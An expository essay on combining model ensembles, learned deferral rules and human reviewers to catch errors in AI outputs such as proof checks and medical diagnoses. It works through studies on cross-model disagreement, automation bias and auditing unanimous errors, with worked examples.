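A second model is more useful when the models can give different wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose the answer most common among four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. On the 2024 AIME problems, this answer was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among Qwen's solutions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6% on OlympiadBench, but by only 2.6 points on GPQA, which could be chance.

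Liu also counted how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 AIME problems, but it happened on 4% of OlympiadBench, 3% of GPQA and 14% of MMLU-Pro. For M models, Liu predicts the rate as

s^M × average of (1 − p)^M

where p is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose p is 0.5 on every question and there are four models. If s is 0.9, they all give the same wrong answer on 4.1% of questions. If s is 0.3, they do so on only 0.05%. Whole-number answers allow many different mistakes, which keeps s low.

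This favourable result is limited because finding no shared errors in 60 problems is compatible with a true shared-error rate of up to about 5%. The panel also answered only 37% of GPQA questions correctly, although Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 63% on Ding's sample, so something in the test setup may have lowered the models' scores.

A second model can also flag errors without producing an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token, meaning each word or part of a word:

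cross-model perplexity = exp[−average of log p(token)]

If the second model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the perplexity is 2.9. If it gives all three 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability, so the perplexity was high.

This method needs no labels or training. On MMLU, it detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73 across pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, at 0.62 against 0.58. On TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better when the models had no text to consult. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

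Having the second model answer the question itself takes more computing time but can work much better. For pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, checking whether the two answers differed gave an AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. In some of these pairs, however, the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first fewer than 40%, so the second model's answers worked almost like an answer key. A team whose items are too hard for every available model has no second model accurate enough to use this way.

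Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the second model has to be more accurate. On MMLU, the gap in accuracy made no clear difference, and models of the same size from different families made some of the best pairs. For example, Qwen2.5-7B detected OLMo-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.90. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model helped, presumably because it had learned facts that the first had not. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85 on the same questions, so a team shouldn't discard a model's own uncertainty in favour of a second model's answers.

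A proof checker that answers only "valid" or "flawed" would benefit less from a second model than a panel solving AIME problems would, because two checkers that are both wrong about a proof must give the same verdict. Asking each checker to name the first wrong step would help when both reject a sound proof. They may well object to different steps, which would show that something is wrong. It wouldn't help when both overlook the same gap, because both would report no error.

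## What happens when disputed items go to people

When a system defers, someone still has to judge the disputed items. Deferring makes the final answers more accurate only if people do better than the system on those items, which are often hard for people too.

### The accuracy of the whole system

The accuracy of the ensemble and its reviewers together is

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy on answered items + (1 − coverage) × people's accuracy on deferred items

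In the invented hard set, the five checkers are unanimous on 600 of 1,000 items and right on 75% of these. The other 400 go to people. If people judge 80% of them correctly, the system gets 450 + 320 = 770 items right, or 77%. If people are right only half the time, it gets 65%. The ensemble's majority would have been right on 56% of the disputed items, so the system would have reached 67.5% without reviewers. Deferring lowers accuracy whenever people do worse than 56% on the disputed items.

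For comparison, the table also shows the easy set, where the checkers dispute 100 of 1,000 items and the majority is right on 72 of those 100.

| Who decides the disputed items | System accuracy, easy | System accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 95.4% | 67.5% |
| People who are right on 50% | 93.2% | 65.0% |
| People who are right on 60% | 94.2% | 69.0% |
| People who are right on 80% | 96.2% | 77.0% |
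| People who are always right | 98.2% | 85.0% |

The majority vote is less accurate on the hard items, so people can improve on it more easily there, but they are probably less accurate on those items too. If experts err 40% of the time, as can happen with specialised physics problems, 400 reviews would raise the hard score by only 1.5 points.

So the team needs to know how accurate people are on the disputed items, and reviewers' overall accuracy may be a poor guide to this. Without reliable labels for hard proofs, the team can at least have two people judge the same proofs separately and count how often they disagree. As with models, the two reviewers' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate.

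### Learning to defer

A threshold on disagreement takes no account of who will receive the disputed items. *Learning to defer* does, by training a system on people's past answers as well as the correct ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the model's mistakes on the items it answers and the expert's mistakes on the items it defers. They prove that the total is lowest if the system defers an item when

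probability that the expert is right ≥ probability of the model's most likely label

Suppose the checkers split three to two on a proof and their majority has a 60% chance of being right. If the expert has only a 50% chance, the system should keep the item despite the dispute. If the checkers are unanimous and have a 90% chance of being right, but the expert has a 99% chance, the system should still defer to the expert.

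To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible outputs and train it with the loss

−log p(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Suppose a proof has a 70% chance of being valid, and the expert judges such proofs correctly 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 39% to "valid", 17% to "flawed" and 44% to "defer", so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, "valid" would get 44% and "defer" 38%, and the system would answer "valid".

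Training both parts together also means the model doesn't have to fit items that the expert handles well, which matters most when the model is too simple to fit everything. In 200 simulated datasets where the expert was good at one of two groups of items, joint training beat separate estimates of the model's and the expert's confidence by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

Mozannar and Sontag also used real human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, from a dataset with about 50 people's answers per picture. They simulated a typical annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system answered 52% of the pictures itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and reached 96.3% overall. Comparing separate confidence estimates gave 95.1% overall, no better than the annotator alone. By the formula above, the annotator was right on about 93% of the pictures that the jointly trained system deferred,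 compared with 95.2% on all pictures.

Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often inoffensive tweets were flagged in African-American English and in other tweets. The difference between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.449 when the system chose between them by confidence.

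Later methods can choose among several experts, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with many of their losses, as with the earlier ones, training can miss a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even if the available models include one.

A more basic problem for the proof checker is that learning to defer requires items with both a person's answer and a trusted one. The team has these for school solutions, where teachers are nearly always right. A rule learned from them could greatly overestimate how well people judge research proofs and send them almost everything. A disagreement threshold avoids that mistake because it doesn't use an estimate of human accuracy, but this also means it can't show whether people will do better than the ensemble.

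### Tests of deferral

Disagreement between doctors can show where one person's verdict isn't enough. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict this disagreement from retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy. They used two methods. The simpler one predicts the spread of grades and then calculates the chance that two doctors would differ, while the other predicts disagreement directly.

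The direct method, which trains a network on disagreement itself, has an advantage when doctors have information the network lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to diagnose disease in one and none in the other. The doctors never disagree about either patient. A network trained to predict diagnoses from the photograph alone would estimate that half of all doctors diagnose disease, which implies that two doctors differ half the time. A network trained on disagreement would correctly predict that they never differ.

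In the main test, the direct method predicted which images doctors would disagree about with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best version of the simpler method. For a second test, three specialists graded each image separately and then discussed it until they agreed. The direct method predicted where the majority of individual grades would differ from this consensus with an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.790 for the simpler method. The direct method also ranked the cases about as well as five doctors' grades did. The results are useful for deciding who needs a second opinion, but the network learned from images that several doctors had graded, and it was not tested on a harder population.

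*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, describes CoDoC, a system that chooses between an existing diagnostic AI and the usual clinical procedure. It learns from past cases which of the two tends to be more accurate at each of the AI's confidence scores. In UK breast screening, the usual procedure is for two people to read each scan, with arbitration if they disagree. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that clinicians would judge a deferred scan as they had in ordinary practice.

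Studies of chest X-ray classifiers often don't measure how well people handle the cases the system declines. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that can abstain on one disease when its entropy is too high and still answer on others. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a similar system reduced balanced error, the average of the error rates on diseased and healthy cases, by 25% to 36% when it answered 70% of the questions. Yesil gives no figure for radiologists' accuracy on the other 30%, so the result shows a lower selective risk but doesn't show that the hospital's diagnoses became more accurate overall.

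The most accurate model may not be the best at deferring. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 test on 200 radiology cases, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, but Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a person.

A system can also defer to stronger models before involving people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) had language models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They started with the cheapest judge and passed the pair to a stronger one if the judge's confidence fell below a threshold. To measure confidence, they prompted each judge five times with different examples of human choices and averaged its probabilities, so that conflicting answers lowered the score. They set the thresholds on 500 pairs with known human preferences, using a stepwise test like the one that certified thresholds on easy items.

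When the target was 85% agreement with people, the judges answered 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair, it agreed with people on only about 78% of them. But the guarantee only covers agreement with people, who can prefer a wrong answer.

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human judgments per pair. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on pairs the judges decided, but only 82% did on pairs where all the judges abstained. The 82% figure probably overstates how often a new annotator would agree with the majority, since each annotator's own vote helps determine the majority. Some of the pairs left undecided may have no better answer, in which case a person's verdict would be no more correct than the opposite one.

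### Reviewers who follow the machine

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people judge deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong.

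The results below are for those unreliable predictions, of which only 10% were right.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Diseases missed | Diseases wrongly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| The AI's prediction | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| A message that the AI defers | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but it also seemed to make clinicians more reluctant to diagnose disease. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% compared with no AI, though the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the abstention message to mean that the disease was absent, even though all of them had passed a check that they understood it. The clinicians also rated these cases as slightly more difficult.

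The 64% directly measures human accuracy on items deferred by an almost ideal rule. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.5%. A real ensemble would be worse at selecting items to defer, and a reviewer of research proofs could be less certain than a hospital doctor diagnosing a familiar disease.

Reviewers can also fail to notice that a system has stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI assistance. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned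 without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked about changes.

Half of the participants had to record their own verdict before they saw the AI's, a common proposal for keeping people independent, and could then revise it. In the last ten trials, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The accuracy of their initial verdicts did not fall significantly over the experiment, but many changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. One limit of the experiment is that the AI failed unusually fast. Another is that the sounds and their visual displays came from different recordings in the last block, so the low final scores may not be due to the AI's verdicts alone.

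Training may not prevent this either. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, held in Pakistan, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, according to Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines*. Those who could consult an AI with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI had no planted errors.

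Evidence is mixed on whether the physician or the AI should answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But Bihorac also cites a trial with 70 physicians in which reasoning scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. In that trial, an AI that had seen a physician's three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of the exchanges examined. When the AI answered first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3%. An AI's agreement is therefore weak confirmation if it has already seen the physician's list.

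The simplest precaution for disputed proofs is to hide the checkers' votes from the reviewer. This loses little information, because the majority is right on only 56% of the disputed hard items. It might still help to show the reviewer which step a checker objected to, since a person can examine that step directly. To avoid the effect that Jabbour and colleagues found, the team could also mix disputed proofs with others, so that the reviewer can't infer that a proof was disputed just from receiving it.

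### Errors that no reviewer sees

If reviewers are right 80% of the time, the system makes 230 errors on the 1,000 hard items. Reviewers make 80 of them. The other 150 occur where all the models agree on a wrong answer, so those items never go to a reviewer. A larger or more varied ensemble may not expose these errors, because different models often make the same mistakes.

A team can look for errors that the whole ensemble agrees on by having people check a random sample of unanimous items. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI's output over time. The team needs a random sample to estimate the error rate. Checking only items that look suspicious could find more errors but would not show how common they are.

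Audits of unanimous items mainly provide information, because they correct few errors. If reviewers are 80% accurate on hard items, whether disputed or unanimous, reviewing 100 disputed items raises the number of right answers from 56 to 80, while reviewing 100 unanimous ones raises it from 75 to 80. It therefore makes sense to use most of the reviewers' time for disputes and a smaller share for audits.

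The reviewers' own mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose they are right with probability h, whether or not the ensemble is. If the ensemble's unanimous verdicts are wrong 25% of the time and h is 80%, reviewers will contradict 35% of them: 20% because the ensemble is wrong and 15% because the reviewers are. The team can correct for this if it knows h:

true error rate = [share contradicted − (1 − h)] / (2h − 1)

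Here the corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 25%. Dividing by 0.60 magnifies sampling error by two-thirds, so the audit needs more items. The correction fails if people and models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if reviewers overlooked the same missing step as the checkers, they would contradict too few verdicts, and the ensemble would look safer than it is.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch. With proofs, a team could take an argument that experts have confirmed and remove the justification for a crucial step. This produces research-level items with known flaws, which are otherwise scarce. However, planted gaps may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the catch rate probably overstates how often reviewers would catch natural gaps.

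Judging an error rate also requires a baseline, such as how often human reviewers make the same error. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that a commercial AI tool for identifying X-rays without disease made critical misses no more often than radiologists did. If reviewers working alone would miss a third of flawed proofs, an ensemble that misses a quarter could still be an improvement.

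### More than a single verdict

A reviewer who can't settle a dispute quickly may need more time, or the authority to delay the decision. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A mathematician who has ten minutes per proof and must choose "valid" or "flawed" has little time to assess the output and little authority to challenge it. Asking the proof's author for a fuller argument at the disputed step could be more useful than asking the reviewer for an immediate verdict.

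Letting an algorithm handle some items can give people more time for the ones deferred to them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied how to divide retinal images between an algorithm and doctors. The doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. The best division had an error rate of roughly 3.5%, partly because several doctors could examine each image the algorithm didn't handle. On about 40% of the images, the algorithm made no errors. The researchers had several doctors' grades for each image, so they could measure the benefit of extra opinions but not of giving one doctor more time.

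With 1,000 reviews, a team can get two or three opinions on each of the 400 disputed items in the hard set. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which would raise system accuracy from 77% to about 81%. If each is right only 45% of the time, their majority is right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. A panel also helps less when its reviewers make the same mistakes. Discussion may bring out an argument that one reviewer missed, but the reviewers should first record their verdicts separately, as the doctors in the second-opinion study did, so that the team can see how much the reviewers disagreed.

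The remaining option is a cautious default, such as treating every disputed proof as unproved. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this option because it treats rejecting a valid proof and accepting a flawed one as equally bad. Suppose accepting a flawed proof is ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one. Accepting a proof is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 91% chance of being valid. If half of the disputed proofs are valid, a proof approved by one reviewer has an 80% chance of being valid, which isn't enough. A two-to-one vote in favor by three such reviewers gives the same 80%, but unanimous approval gives 98% if their errors are independent. The team could therefore accept a disputed proof only when all three approve it.

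The right default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. An unproved theorem can usually wait, but a patient who can't breathe may need treatment before anyone resolves the dispute. The missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues show that not acting can also do harm.
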